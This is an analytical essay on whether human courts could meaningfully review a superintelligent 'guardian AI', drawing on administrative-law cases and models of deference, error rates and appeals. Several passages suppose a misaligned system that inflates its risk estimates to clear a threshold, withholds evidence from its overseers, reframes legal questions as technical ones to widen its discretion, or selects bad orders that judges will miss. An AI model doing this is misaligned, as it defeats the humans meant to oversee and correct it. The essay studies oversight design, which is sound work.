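# Judicial review of a decision-maker far more capable than its judges

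## What would it mean for a court to review a superintelligent decision-maker?

In judicial review, a court examines whether another public body acted lawfully and can set its decision aside. Courts review the decisions of ministers, regulators, prison authorities and local councils. These bodies often know far more about their subjects than the judges do, and courts have had to work out how much weight to give that knowledge. The problem would be much harder if the body were an artificial superintelligence, which *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) defines as AI agents that outperform humans generally at cognitive tasks and economically valuable work. Kolt expects such agents to write, interpret and enforce law as well as to obey or break it.

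Several writers have imagined giving a superintelligent system authority to restrain people and states, usually to prevent catastrophes. Any system in that role can be called a "guardian AI." Human courts can check a guardian AI only if judges can tell when it has gone wrong, and it is not at all clear that they could.

### Proposals for a guardian AI

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length plan for building benevolent machines, describes an early version of such a decision-maker. Its "Sysop" is a superintelligence that runs all the matter in the Solar System much as an operating system runs a computer, "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". Yudkowsky argues that if many superintelligences each ran their own territory, one would eventually attack the others or torture its own inhabitants behind defences that nobody could break. A single underlying system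 would prevent both. People who disliked interference might not notice the Sysop until they tried to turn some matter into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house and got an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admits that this picture is far too human. But if forbidden acts fail when attempted, as they do in this picture, a court can do little except decide afterwards whether the system was right to block them.

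*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposes an AI "somewhat above the human level", meaning perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. Goertzel, an AI researcher, would give it worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would stop people from developing technologies that threatened its work, and within 200 years it would hand control to a more intelligent AI. Two of its built-in goals do some of what a court might do. It would have a strong inhibition against acts that a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance, and it would have to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggested that it had misread its goals. But the proposal includes no court or appeal, and the nanny itself would judge what the majority would think and whether its critics had a point. Goertzel concedes that it might also misinterpret the instruction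 to keep an open mind.

Something closer to constitutional law appears in Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. Rost does not advocate building anything, but sets out what a limited superintelligent authority would have to look like before political theory could assess it:

- The system far exceeds every human and human institution across a broad range of the abilities that governing requires.
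- A constitution confines its authority to a stated domain, such as monitoring existential risks or verifying that states comply with a treaty.
- National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything else.
- Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the system's role.
- The arrangement lapses unless humans periodically renew it.

Rost suggests that limits on the system's mandate that independent reviewers could enforce might help stop its authority from growing. Courts have an obvious place in such a scheme, because somebody has to decide where the system's stated domain ends.

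Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to carry out its mandate. The discussion from here on makes a slightly stronger assumption, that the guardian AI obeys every court ruling against it. This is a large assumption. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making a nanny AI safe would require solving most or all of the problems of building a fully friendly AI. If the AI does obey, the remaining question is whether the judges are able to review its decisions.

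### A laboratory and a tribunal

Suppose a treaty lets a guardian AI stop research that poses a serious risk of a pandemic. A national laboratory is studying how a family of animal viruses adapts to new hosts, hoping to prepare vaccines early. The guardian AI orders the laboratory to end this research but leaves its other work alone. The AI estimates a 2 in 100 chance that the research will cause a pandemic within ten years. The laboratory's own scientists put the chance below 1 in 10,000. The state that runs the laboratory challenges the order before a tribunal of human judges, created by the same treaty, which can uphold the order or set it aside.

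The judges must form a view from the evidence and arguments in front of them, because later events will not settle the disagreement. If the work stays stopped, it will cause no pandemic, whoever was right. If the tribunal lets the work resume and ten years pass without a pandemic, that will not show the guardian AI was wrong, because the AI gave that outcome a 98% chance.

The judges' task depends on whether they are reviewing the order or deciding the matter afresh. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review* explains that, in England and Wales, judicial review concerns how a public body reached its decision, and the court does not substitute the decision it thinks correct. A body that loses may lawfully make the same decision again. On this model, the tribunal might set the order aside because the guardian AI never gave the laboratory a hearing, and the AI might issue an identical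 order the following week after a proper hearing. A party who thinks the decision itself is wrong may need to appeal to a higher court instead.

American courts go further into the substance. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, they set aside action that exceeds an agency's authority, violates constitutional rights, skips a required procedure or is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" (Congressional Research Service, *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action*, 2025). To apply that last phrase, judges ask whether the agency examined the relevant data and whether its explanation connects the facts to its choice. But the Supreme Court has told judges not to substitute their judgment for the agency's.

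American courts also will not review a decision when the statute leaves them "no law to apply". The exception is narrow, but the drafters of the guardian AI's treaty would have to keep it in mind. If the treaty allowed the system to act "whenever it judges action necessary", the tribunal would have no standard for reviewing its orders, however able its judges were.

### The ladder of standards

The laboratory's case raises several kinds of question. Whether the treaty's word "research" covers computer simulations of viruses is a question of law. Which viruses the laboratory keeps in its freezers is a question of fact. The 2-in-100 estimate is a prediction. Whether a risk of that size is worth taking to get vaccines earlier is a question of policy, and two people who agreed on every fact and probability could still answer it differently.

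A standard of review sets how wrong a decision must look before a court may set it aside. The standard varies with the kind of question and the kind of body that answered it. Lawyers often rank the standards by increasing deference, which is the weight a court gives to a decision because of who made it, beyond the force of the reasons offered. The table follows the order in Georgetown Law's *Identifying and Understanding Standards of Review* (2019), with the laboratory's case added.

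| Standard | What the court asks | Typical American use | In the laboratory's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| De novo | What is the right answer? | Questions of law | Does "research" include simulation? |
| Clearly erroneous | Is the finding plainly wrong? | Questions of fact | Does the laboratory hold the viruses named in the order? |
| Substantial evidence | Could a reasonable person find this on the evidence? | Jury verdicts, formal agency decisions | Do the safety records support a finding of past leaks? |
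| Arbitrary and capricious | Did the body weigh what mattered and explain itself? | Informal agency decisions | Does the 2-in-100 estimate rest on stated reasons? |
| Abuse of discretion | Was this choice open to the body? | Discretionary decisions | Could the system order a full stop instead of tighter containment? |
| No review | Nothing | Some agency actions, decisions not to prosecute | Why did the system leave a rival laboratory alone? |

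Courts tend to review predictions less strictly. The Congressional Research Service notes that American courts are sometimes especially deferential when an agency makes a predictive judgment on scientific grounds. In 1983 the Supreme Court endorsed extra deference to "predictive or scientific judgments" in environmental cases. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) reports that the Court has since told judges to defer substantially on nearly every choice that agencies make in an environmental review. If the tribunal followed the same approach, it would examine the meaning of "research" closely but give much less scrutiny to the number on which the whole order depends.

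Another problem with the more deferential standards is that they measure decisions against human reasonableness. English judges can overturn a decision as irrational if no reasonable person could have made it, a test that public bodies rarely fail, according to the Institute for Government. American judges can strike down a decision too implausible to be "ascribed to a difference in view or the product of agency expertise". Judges can apply that test to a human agency because they have a rough idea of what expertise can and cannot explain. With a superintelligence, almost any strange-looking order might be the product of expertise that the judges lack. If they kept treating strangeness as a sign of error, they would block some of the system's best decisions along with its worst, but if they stopped, the test would rule out almost nothing.

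### Five jobs of review

Review has purposes besides correcting errors, so a tribunal might still be worth having even if it could not check the 2-in-100 estimate.

Correction is the most demanding job for the judges because they have to recognise a wrong answer. Some wrong answers are easy to spot. If the order is based on the claim that the laboratory holds a virus it has never held, the judges can find the mistake by checking an inventory, even if they don't understand virology as well as the guardian AI does.

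Review also keeps a body within its mandate. In the Supreme Court's words, an American agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers it, and courts enforce the limits of that power. Even a weak reviewer can do this quite well when the limits are clear. If the guardian AI ordered the state to rewrite its tax code, the tribunal could reject the order without hearing any scientific evidence. The laboratory's case is harder. The treaty covers only research that poses a *serious* risk, so whether the order falls within the mandate depends on the risk estimate that the judges cannot check. The drafters could have tied the mandate to something easier to verify, such as a list of named pathogens, but the guardian AI would then have been powerless against any danger not on the list. Rost expects pressure on the limits of the mandate in any case, because a very capable system will keep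 finding connections between its own domain and others.

A third job is to protect rights. British courts can overturn decisions that are incompatible with the rights in the Human Rights Act 1998. They can also intervene when a decision-maker who should be impartial was biased or failed to hear the people affected. Judges can establish whether the laboratory had a chance to answer the case against it. It is harder for them to decide whether stopping its scientists' work was a justified interference with their freedom, because that depends partly on how large the danger was.

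Courts can also require a decision-maker to give reasons. American courts judge an agency's action only on the grounds the agency gave, and they reject bare conclusions. In 2024 the Supreme Court put an air-pollution rule on hold because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to respond adequately to a public comment. A tribunal could likewise send back a superintelligence's order if it gave a probability but no argument. This has some value even if the judges learn little from the answer, because other scientists can read the published reasons and challenge them. But a superintelligence would presumably write persuasive reasons for a bad order too.

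Finally, the prospect of review can make a body careful in advance. It changes how agencies behave, though some of their effort goes into paperwork. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes a recent revision of the American limit on fine particles in the air. Changing that one number took three years, some 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble. Caputo attributes part of the burden on agencies to defensive documentation and to procedural requirements that litigation has made heavier. A guardian AI would respond to review only if its designers made losing a case matter to it. It might then take more care over the truth, or study what persuades judges. The tribunal can encourage care without hearing many cases, but it needs a real chance of catching a bad order.

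### Meaningful review and the capability gap

Review is meaningful when its outcome depends on whether the decision was in fact wrong or unlawful, so that bad orders are struck down more often than good ones. A tribunal can follow every procedure without meeting this standard. Suppose the guardian AI issues 100 orders and 10 are mistaken. A tribunal that upholds all of them is right 90 times, but its approval gives no information about which orders are mistaken. A tribunal that strikes down 10 at random looks independent, but on average it removes one bad order and nine good ones, leaving everyone worse off. The approval rate alone therefore does not show whether the tribunal is a rubber stamp or whether its judges understand the orders they review.

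Courts already struggle to review decision-makers with more expertise than their judges. Caputo describes a "capability-accountability trap" in which governments need expert bodies to manage complicated technologies, but the expertise that makes those bodies useful also makes them hard to oversee. As the subjects grew harder, courts relied more on reviewing procedure in place of substance. When they did review substance, they often asked whether a decision was plausible rather than whether it was correct. While deliberating with colleagues on a technical air-pollution case in the 1980s, Justice John Paul Stevens said, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." A judge who follows that rule still provides meaningful review, but only of questions the judge understands.

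The extent of the confusion depends on the capability gap, the difference in ability between the decision-maker and its reviewer. Rost calls the gap bounded if reviewers can still assess the work independently, and radical if they no longer can. The gap between a central bank and the legislators who oversee it is bounded. The bank knows more about money, but with the help of staff economists the legislators can see whether inflation is on target, follow the bank's explanations and replace its leaders. Rost does not claim a sharp threshold between bounded and radical gaps.

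It also matters why a reviewer cannot follow the reasoning. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, provided they received warnings about its limits. The developer claimed trade secrecy, so nobody outside the company could inspect the program, although it was a simple statistical model that people could have understood. Rost calls this opacity and distinguishes it from incomprehensibility, where people have full access to the reasoning and still cannot follow it. Disclosure or better tools can remove opacity but not incomprehensibility. Rost expects incomprehensibility to be normal in a superintelligence, arguing that its advantage would come from mental operations that humans cannot perform.

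That doesn't seem to hold for every decision. A system might discover a danger in a way no human could retrace, then point to a cracked filter in the laboratory's ventilation that anyone can inspect. Rost allows that the classification is open to debate, and that much of the problem would become an engineering one if the obstacle proved to be opacity after all. The gap may also differ between questions in a single case. The gap between the tribunal and the guardian AI is probably bounded on what the freezers contain and whether the laboratory got a hearing, but it may be radical on the 2-in-100 estimate, which the state came to the tribunal to contest.

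## When should a judge overrule someone who is usually right?

The tribunal in the laboratory's case can uphold every order that depends on a prediction it cannot check. This takes no expertise, and it may be the best a less capable reviewer can do.

### The case for never overruling

Suppose the guardian AI gets 1% of its orders wrong, and judges deciding the same questions alone would get 20% wrong. When the two disagree, the AI is far more likely to be right, so a judge who cares about correct outcomes should side with it. The philosopher Joseph Raz based his theory of legitimate authority on a related idea, that people sometimes follow their own reasons better by obeying someone else.

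If judges generally defer but step in when they feel very sure, the resulting decisions can be less accurate than those the least accurate party would make alone. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves this for a setting in which two or more agents each give a probability on a yes-or-no question and a fixed rule turns the probabilities into one answer. Each agent is calibrated, meaning that the things it rates 70% likely turn out true 70% of the time. The paper sets a minimal standard, that the rule never do worse than the least accurate agent. Any rule that meets this standard in every possible setting must follow the same agent every time, except when another agent is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities, majority voting and trusting whoever is most confident all fail the standard.

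Being 95% sure is not enough to justify overruling the AI, because the judge's confidence doesn't account for the AI's opinion. Suppose a calibrated judge is 95% sure of each of 1,000 answers and is right on 950. The AI disagrees with 45 of those answers. If the AI does well on the questions the judge gets wrong, 40 of those disagreements might be among the judge's 50 mistakes. The judge would then be right in only 5 of the 45 disagreements, or 11%, despite being 95% sure each time.

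The theorem leaves some room for review. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the main power to decide and letting the other override only obvious mistakes. They also note that people can do better than the theorem allows if they have data on past disagreements and how these turned out. A tribunal could build such a record on what laboratories keep in their freezers, but not on the 2-in-100 estimate, because once research is stopped, no one can find out who was right about it.

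The case for deference also gets stronger over time. In the model from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), letting the AI decide alone eventually becomes the better choice if AI keeps improving while people get no better at using it.

### What a disagreement is worth

Whether a judge should act on a disagreement depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the decision-maker's error rate and *d* the chance that the judge's test flags a wrong decision. Let *f* be the false alarm rate, the share of correct decisions that the test wrongly flags. Then

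chance that a flagged decision is wrong = *ed* / (*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*)

The top of the fraction is the number of wrong decisions the test flags, and the bottom is the number of all decisions it flags. On a yes-or-no question where both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overruling helps only if the fraction exceeds one half. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives the same threshold for people working with a more accurate AI. If the final decision differs from the AI's only where the human disagrees, the pair beats the AI alone exactly when the AI was wrong in more than half of the cases where the human's view prevailed. Doctors met that condition in three of the seven clinical studies examined in the paper.

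The numbers that follow are illustrative. A judge who decides each case afresh and is right 80% of the time will disagree with 80% of wrong decisions and 20% of right ones, so *d* is 80% and *f* is 20%. If a guardian AI with a 1% error rate issues 10,000 orders, 100 are wrong. A judge who overruled every order they disagreed with would overrule 80 of those, along with 1,980 of the 9,900 correct orders. Only 3.9% of the overruled orders would have been wrong, and the number of mistakes would rise from 100 to 2,000.

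A narrower test does much better. The judges might ask whether the order rests on a demonstrably false claim, such as the presence of a virus the laboratory has never held, rather than whether they agree with the order. Suppose this test flags 90% of wrong orders and only 1% of right ones. Among 100 wrong orders and 9,900 right ones, it would flag 90 wrong orders and 99 right ones, so 48% of its flags would be correct, just short of break-even. The 90% is generous, since many wrong orders will contain no plainly false claim. If the test caught only 30% of wrong orders, 23% of its flags would be correct.

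Rearranging the formula shows that overruling does more good than harm only if *d*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, which is 99 when the error rate is 1%. Even a test that caught every mistake would therefore have to raise false alarms on fewer than 1 in 99 correct orders. If the AI improved until it erred once in 1,000 orders, the ratio would have to exceed 999. A court reviewing a very accurate system therefore gains little from catching more errors unless it also raises extremely few false alarms. Of the standards of review, de novo would be the worst choice for the risk estimate, though it might suit other questions where the AI lacks this advantage.

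Someone who is bad at telling good advice from bad may do best by accepting nearly all of it when the adviser is more accurate than they are. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches this result for AI advice, using a similar model of hits and false alarms.

### Doubts about the system's aims

The 1% error rate assumes that the guardian AI pursues the treaty's purpose. But a system could obey every ruling and still misunderstand that purpose, for instance by giving almost no weight to the value of vaccines. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it pursues a wrong aim, and that half its orders are mistaken if it does. The overall error rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%. A judge who overrules the AI on bare disagreement would now be right 20% of the time, which still isn't enough to justify overruling it. A judge who applies the narrow test would be right 85% of the time.

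This uncertainty also makes each proven mistake very informative. Of the 5.9 mistakes expected in 100 orders, 5 come from the possibility that the system's aim is wrong. A single proven mistake would therefore raise the chance of a wrong aim from 10% to about 85%. The judges should then expect the next order to be wrong about 42% of the time, and if they disagreed with it, even without proof, they would be right about three times in four. A court would therefore do better to keep a public record of the system's proven errors, including trivial ones, than to treat every case separately.

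The threshold of one half also changes when the two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm. If overruling a correct order does harm *R*, and upholding a wrong one does harm *W*, the court should overrule only when the chance that the order is wrong exceeds *R*/(*R* + *W*).

Suppose a pandemic would kill 10 million people and the laboratory's early work on vaccines would save 20,000. If the AI's 2-in-100 estimate is right, letting the research resume causes 200,000 deaths on average and saves 20,000 lives, a net loss of 180,000. If the laboratory's figure of 1 in 10,000 is right, resuming causes 1,000 deaths on average, for a net gain of 19,000 lives. The tribunal should let the research go ahead only if it is more than 90% sure that the laboratory is right, so the narrow test's 85% would not be enough.

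This rule is flawed because the threshold depends on the AI's own estimate. If the AI had put the risk at 20 in 100, the tribunal would have needed to be 99% sure before overruling it. The higher the AI's estimate, the harder it is to overrule, even if the AI has overestimated the risk.

The threshold would be lower for some other orders. If the guardian AI ordered a scientist detained for life, upholding a wrong order might be nine times as bad as setting aside a right one. The threshold would then fall to 10%, and judges who doubted the system's aims could reasonably set the order aside just because they disagreed with it.

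The court's choice of remedy matters too. If the research stays on hold while the AI answers the tribunal's questions, a false alarm causes only a delay. When that delay does a fiftieth as much harm as a wrong order, a judge should send an order back if the chance that it is wrong is above about 2%. Even a judge whose disagreements are right 3.9% of the time should therefore send back an order she disagrees with. This helps only if a second look would correct a wrong order.

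### Letting the losers choose the cases

A court that hears only some orders can do much better if the wrong ones are more likely to reach it. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) gives this as the reason legal systems let losing parties start appeals. They often know something about whether the decision was mistaken, and the higher court can use that knowledge without re-examining every case.

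In Shavell's model, losers appeal when they expect to gain more than the appeal costs. This can limit appeals to wrong decisions even if judges are only somewhat more likely to reverse wrong decisions than right ones. Suppose that winning is worth $1 million to the laboratory and that the tribunal sets aside 80% of wrong orders and 20% of right ones. An appeal is then worth $800,000 on average if the order was wrong and $200,000 if it was right. If appealing costs anything between those amounts, the laboratory will appeal only wrong orders. The state can bring the cost into that range with a fee or a subsidy.

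Real appeals would separate wrong orders from right ones much less cleanly. Suppose losers appeal 60% of wrong orders and 5% of right ones. Of the guardian AI's 10,000 orders, the tribunal would hear 60 wrong ones and 495 right ones, so 10.8% of appealed orders would be wrong, compared with 1% of all orders. The table shows how often each test would be correct when it flags an order.

| Orders under review (illustrative) | Error rate | Bare disagreement | Narrow test |
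|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 1% | 3.9% | 48% |
| All orders, with a 10% chance of a wrong aim | 5.9% | 20% | 85% |
| Appeals only | 10.8% | 33% | 92% |
| Appeals only, with a 10% chance of a wrong aim | 43% | 75% | 99% |

Using the narrow test only on appeals would cut total mistakes from 100 to about 51. Forty wrong orders would never reach the court, the judges would miss 6 more, and they would set aside 5 correct ones. This assumes that the test works as well on appeals as on other orders. In practice, losing parties would probably appeal the orders that look worst, and some correct orders look terrible, so the false alarm rate would be higher.

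There is also a logical difficulty, which Schwartz raised in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1995), soon after Shavell's article appeared. If only the victims of mistakes appeal, a clever judge should reverse every appealed decision. But then everyone would appeal, and appeals would no longer separate wrong decisions from right ones. Shavell answered in *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996) that judges are supposed to decide on what happened at trial, and that other lawyers would think it unseemly for a judge to cite the appeal itself as a reason to reverse. Schwartz had already objected that judges have no incentive to follow such a rule once the appeal is in front of them.

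The treaty could at least set in advance a narrow test for overruling a guardian AI. A laboratory appealing a correct order would then have a 1% chance of winning, compared with 20% if the judges overruled the AI whenever they disagreed with it. Laboratories would be less tempted to bring weak appeals, which would help to keep strong cases sorted from weak ones.

Human appeals are not sorted very well. Shavell (2010) reports in *On the Design of the Appeals Process* that Americans bring hundreds of thousands of appeals a year and that about three-quarters fail. One reason is that people who appeal do not pay the full costs they impose on the court and the other side. Appeals can still be useful when most of them fail. In the example above, the narrow test rejects 89% of appeals and still removes about half of all mistakes.

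The bigger worry is that the losers may know no more than the system does. The laboratory knows what is in its freezers and whether anyone asked for its side, but it probably doesn't know the chance of a pandemic better than the guardian AI does. It might appeal because it wants to continue its work. If losers were as likely to appeal a right order as a wrong one, 1% of the appealed orders would still be wrong.

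Appeals are also one-sided. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) explains that when only one party can appeal, the threat of review does not discourage decisions that wrongly favour that party. If the guardian AI mistakenly let a dangerous laboratory continue, the people at risk would have no order to challenge and might never learn of the danger.

The same article analyses decision-makers who foresee appeals. In Shavell's basic model, a decision-maker with its own preferences moves as far from the correct decision as it can without making an appeal worthwhile for the loser. Nobody appeals, but the threat of appeal still keeps the decision close to the correct one. If the parties are unsure how the court would rule, however, the decision-maker follows the ruling the parties expect instead of making the best decision. A guardian AI that cared about being upheld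 might likewise issue the orders that less capable judges would have chosen, in which case review would make its decisions worse.

A system with a wrong aim could also use its predictions to select bad orders that the judges will miss, which would lower *d*. Judges might lower *d* themselves by reading the AI's reasoning before forming a view. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's low-confidence answers adopted wrong answers more often than not.

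The court's interventions can be worthwhile even when *d*, the share of wrong orders it flags, is low. With a 1% false alarm rate and a 10.8% error rate among appeals, a flagged order is more likely wrong than right, and so worth overruling, as long as *d* is above about 8%. But at that level the court lets through about 92% of the wrong orders it hears, so it provides almost no protection.

### Deferring to an opinion but not to an order

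An order contains more than a prediction, and a court can defer to one part without accepting the rest. The definition of deference in *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein, Salow and colleagues, 2021) makes this easier to see. You defer to an expert if, whatever decision you face, you would rather make it using the expert's opinions than your own. The paper shows that this is equivalent to always expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours.

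Their definition is meant to handle "modest" experts, who are not certain that they deserve deference. An older principle, Reflection, requires you to copy the expert's probabilities, which leads to a contradiction when the expert is modest. Suppose the judges learn that the AI's opinions are the best available, while the AI itself gives that a 90% chance. If the judges copy its opinions, they must adopt its 10% doubt about something they have just learned for certain. A weaker version, New Reflection, avoids the contradiction but is too permissive. It would let you count as deferring to an "anti-expert", someone whose opinions you expected to mislead you.

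The condition in *Deference Done Better* is demanding because it covers *any* decision, so high average accuracy does not satisfy it. If the judges would rather use their own opinion on whether the laboratory received a hearing, they do not defer to the guardian AI on everything, and there is no reason they should.

The definition also concerns only the expert's opinions. The judges could accept the 2-in-100 estimate and still set the order aside, because the treaty permits intervention only above 5 in 100, or because the AI's own figures show that tighter containment would remove nearly all of the danger. In both cases they would use the AI's opinions to reach a different decision. This seems to me the most promising answer to the case for total deference, since it works even when the judges cannot improve on any of the AI's estimates. But it requires a treaty rule that the judges can apply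 to the estimate. If the treaty requires only a "serious" danger and the judges let the AI decide what counts as serious, accepting the estimate will usually mean accepting the order. The AI could also inflate its estimate from 2 in 100 to 6 in 100 so that the order would stand.

### Why judges might stop looking

Even if judges know when they ought to intervene, they may have little reason to do the work. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior and a subordinate must choose among projects that look alike until someone investigates them, and some are so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. A superior who has investigated picks the best project. One who has not keeps formal authority but leaves real authority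 to an informed subordinate, approving whatever the subordinate proposes because the two share enough interests that the proposal beats the alternatives.

Rubber-stamping in this model is a sensible response to knowing less. It is also self-reinforcing, because the superior gains less from investigating as the subordinate becomes better informed and more closely aligned. Suppose the subordinate's favourite project gives the superior 95% of the value of the superior's best project. If the subordinate is informed half the time, becoming informed gains the superior about 52% of the best project's value on average. If the subordinate is always informed, the gain is 5%.

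If a guardian AI worked well for years, its judges would have better things to do than learn enough virology to improve on orders that were nearly always right. But the tribunal needs that knowledge because there is a 10% chance that the system's aim is wrong, and the judges might have lost it by the time a problem appeared.

Aghion and Tirole describe some arrangements that would help. An uninformed superior can refuse to approve a proposal until the subordinate provides checkable information that rules out the harmful projects. The tribunal could similarly require proof that the laboratory holds a listed virus before an order takes effect. Alternatively, the subordinate can act without permission, and the superior steps in afterwards only if the loss is large enough to justify reversing the decision.

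Both arrangements need information to reach the superior, but the model suggests that a subordinate with sufficiently different aims will withhold it so that the superior doesn't learn enough to overrule its choices. The guardian AI would therefore be least likely to volunteer useful evidence when its aims were wrong. Since it obeys the court, the judges could order it to disclose the evidence, but they would have to know what to ask for.

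### Courts that chose to defer

Vermeule (2016) argues in *Law's Abnegation* that American judges deliberately, and rightly, gave up power to agencies. Over time, they let agencies set policy, find facts, interpret ambiguous statutes and even define the limits of their own jurisdiction. Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, says the main reasons were "not political but internal and legal". In his account, judges worked through their own principles and concluded that agencies had more technical competence and democratic legitimacy than courts did.

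Vermeule uses Dworkin's method to argue against Dworkin's conclusion. According to a critical review published by the Federalist Society, he claims that deference both fits the history of American administrative law and justifies it.

The point about competence is stronger for a guardian AI, and the figures above support it. The point about legitimacy applies less easily, because American agencies answer to an elected president and Congress, whereas the guardian AI would have only the legitimacy that its treaty and human overseers gave it. Jurisdiction is the most worrying item on Vermeule's list, because if a court let a superintelligence decide the limits of its own authority, the court would have very little left to review.

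Reviewers disagreed about Vermeule's book. Schuck, in *Law's Province*, found the argument "utterly convincing", while the Federalist Society's reviewer found it unpersuasive. *The Constitution of Abnegation* (2017) accepts much of it, agreeing that judges should not demand exhaustive explanations when agencies make policy at the frontiers of knowledge. But it disputes Vermeule's claim that the compromise associated with *Crowell v. Benson*, a 1932 Supreme Court decision, is unstable. Under that compromise, courts decide questions of law and agencies decide questions of policy. Vermeule thinks it must eventually give way to either full deference or judicial supremacy. Jeffrey Pojanowski, another law professor, has defended a modern form of the compromise, which *Neo-?* (2020) summarises as courts judging questions of law afresh and deferring substantially on policy.

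Another reply to Vermeule, *Administrative Law Working Itself Impure* (2017), warned that judges would defer less if conservatives who rejected his reading of history filled the courts. The Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in 2024. That is good evidence against the idea that courts can only become more deferential, but it doesn't show that Vermeule's reasons for deference were bad.

Taking back the power to interpret would not necessarily shrink a decision-maker's authority. Vermeule (2024) notes that objecting to deference is different from objecting to broad grants of power. A tribunal might interpret the guardian AI's treaty without deferring to the system and still conclude that the treaty gives it enormous discretion.

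Under the *Crowell* compromise, the tribunal would decide what "serious risk" means and the guardian AI would estimate the risk. This division works only as long as the judges can tell the two questions apart. The AI could gain discretion by presenting a dispute about the treaty as a dispute about viruses, and the judges might not notice.

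## How have American courts reviewed science they could not follow?

The treaty's phrase "serious risk" raises questions of both law and science, and American judges have had to interpret a very similar one. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the agency decided that lead in petrol met this test and ordered refiners to cut it over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. Refiners and makers of lead additives challenged the order in the federal appeals court in Washington.

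The legal question in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) was fairly easy. The companies argued that "endanger" required proof of actual harm, while the EPA read it as a significant risk of harm. The court agreed with the EPA, noting that a hurricane can endanger a town that escapes untouched. The science was much harder because people take in lead from food and old paint as well as from petrol, and nobody can tell where lead in the blood came from, so no study could isolate the harm from petrol alone.

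A panel of three judges first struck the order down, two to one. Nine judges then reheard the case and upheld the order, five to four. Both the majority and the dissenters went through the studies in detail. The majority accepted one that found more lead in the blood of women living within four metres of a highway (23.1 micrograms per 100 grams) than in women living further away (about 17.5). It let the EPA discount a study of London taxi drivers, which had found no difference between day and night shifts, because nobody had measured how much lead the drivers were breathing. The dissenters found a "paucity of scientific evidence" in the same record. They added that every other government department asked to comment had criticised the EPA's conclusions.

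Later evidence supported the agency, as Americans' blood lead levels fell sharply when leaded petrol disappeared. The first panel's close review of the science had led it to find a problem that did not exist.

### Bazelon and Leventhal

David Bazelon, the court's chief judge, voted to uphold the order but wrote separately, because he thought the case showed that judges who assess scientific evidence themselves can reach opposing conclusions that each sound plausible but are too simple. He wrote that substantive review of such evidence by "technically illiterate judges" is "dangerously unreliable". He argued that courts would do more good by making agencies follow procedures that exposed their reasoning to scientists and the public. He didn't rule out striking down an irrational scientific decision, but he thought judges should be more reluctant to do so the less they understood the evidence.

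Harold Leventhal, who also voted to uphold the order, took this as advice to stop reviewing technical decisions. Congress had given agencies very broad powers, he wrote, and courts had allowed this because judges would check that agencies stayed within their limits and acted rationally. If judges stopped checking whenever the subject was technical, agencies would keep those powers without the check. The same argument would apply to the guardian AI's treaty if states had signed it only because it included a tribunal.

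Leventhal summed up his position as "Restraint, yes, abdication, no." He thought judges needed enough background to follow the agency's reasoning, as they already acquired in patent cases, but he did not expect them to become experts. They should uphold decisions they would not have made themselves unless those decisions were irrational or discriminatory. But he wrote "Better no judicial review at all than a charade", because a judge who approved a decision without understanding it would give it undeserved authority.

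Leventhal could point to *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a dispute over a highway through a Memphis park. There, the Supreme Court told judges to examine the facts carefully, even though the final test was narrow. Still, judges must learn a lot to follow Leventhal's approach. Nachmany (2024) quotes Patricia Wald, who later served on Leventhal's court, saying that the law requires "a great deal" of judges who must understand dozens of agencies, from shipping to nuclear energy. A tribunal that reviewed only one guardian AI could at least specialise.

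### A car that ran cleaner with age

Leventhal (1973), in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, had already shown what he had in mind. Congress had required 1975 cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel (hydrocarbons) than 1970 models. Manufacturers could get a one-year delay if they showed that the technology was not available. Of about 500 test cars, only one had met the limits, and none had run for the 50,000 miles over which the limits applied. The EPA refused the delay anyway, because it predicted that the companies would succeed. Its forecast used a simple formula:

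emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

The EPA used factors of 0.80 for hydrocarbons and 0.83 for carbon monoxide for Ford's cars, which meant the cars would get cleaner as they aged. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the question, used a factor of 2.5. The hydrocarbon limit was 0.41 grams per mile, so a car could emit 0.51 grams at 4,000 miles and still pass under the EPA's factor, but only 0.16 under the Academy's.

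A factor below 1 could make sense, because the EPA assumed owners would replace the catalytic converter once. But the agency never explained why Ford's emissions would not get worse. Elsewhere in its analysis, it used figures showing that converters on Ford cars removed only 21% to 53% of hydrocarbons after 50,000 miles.

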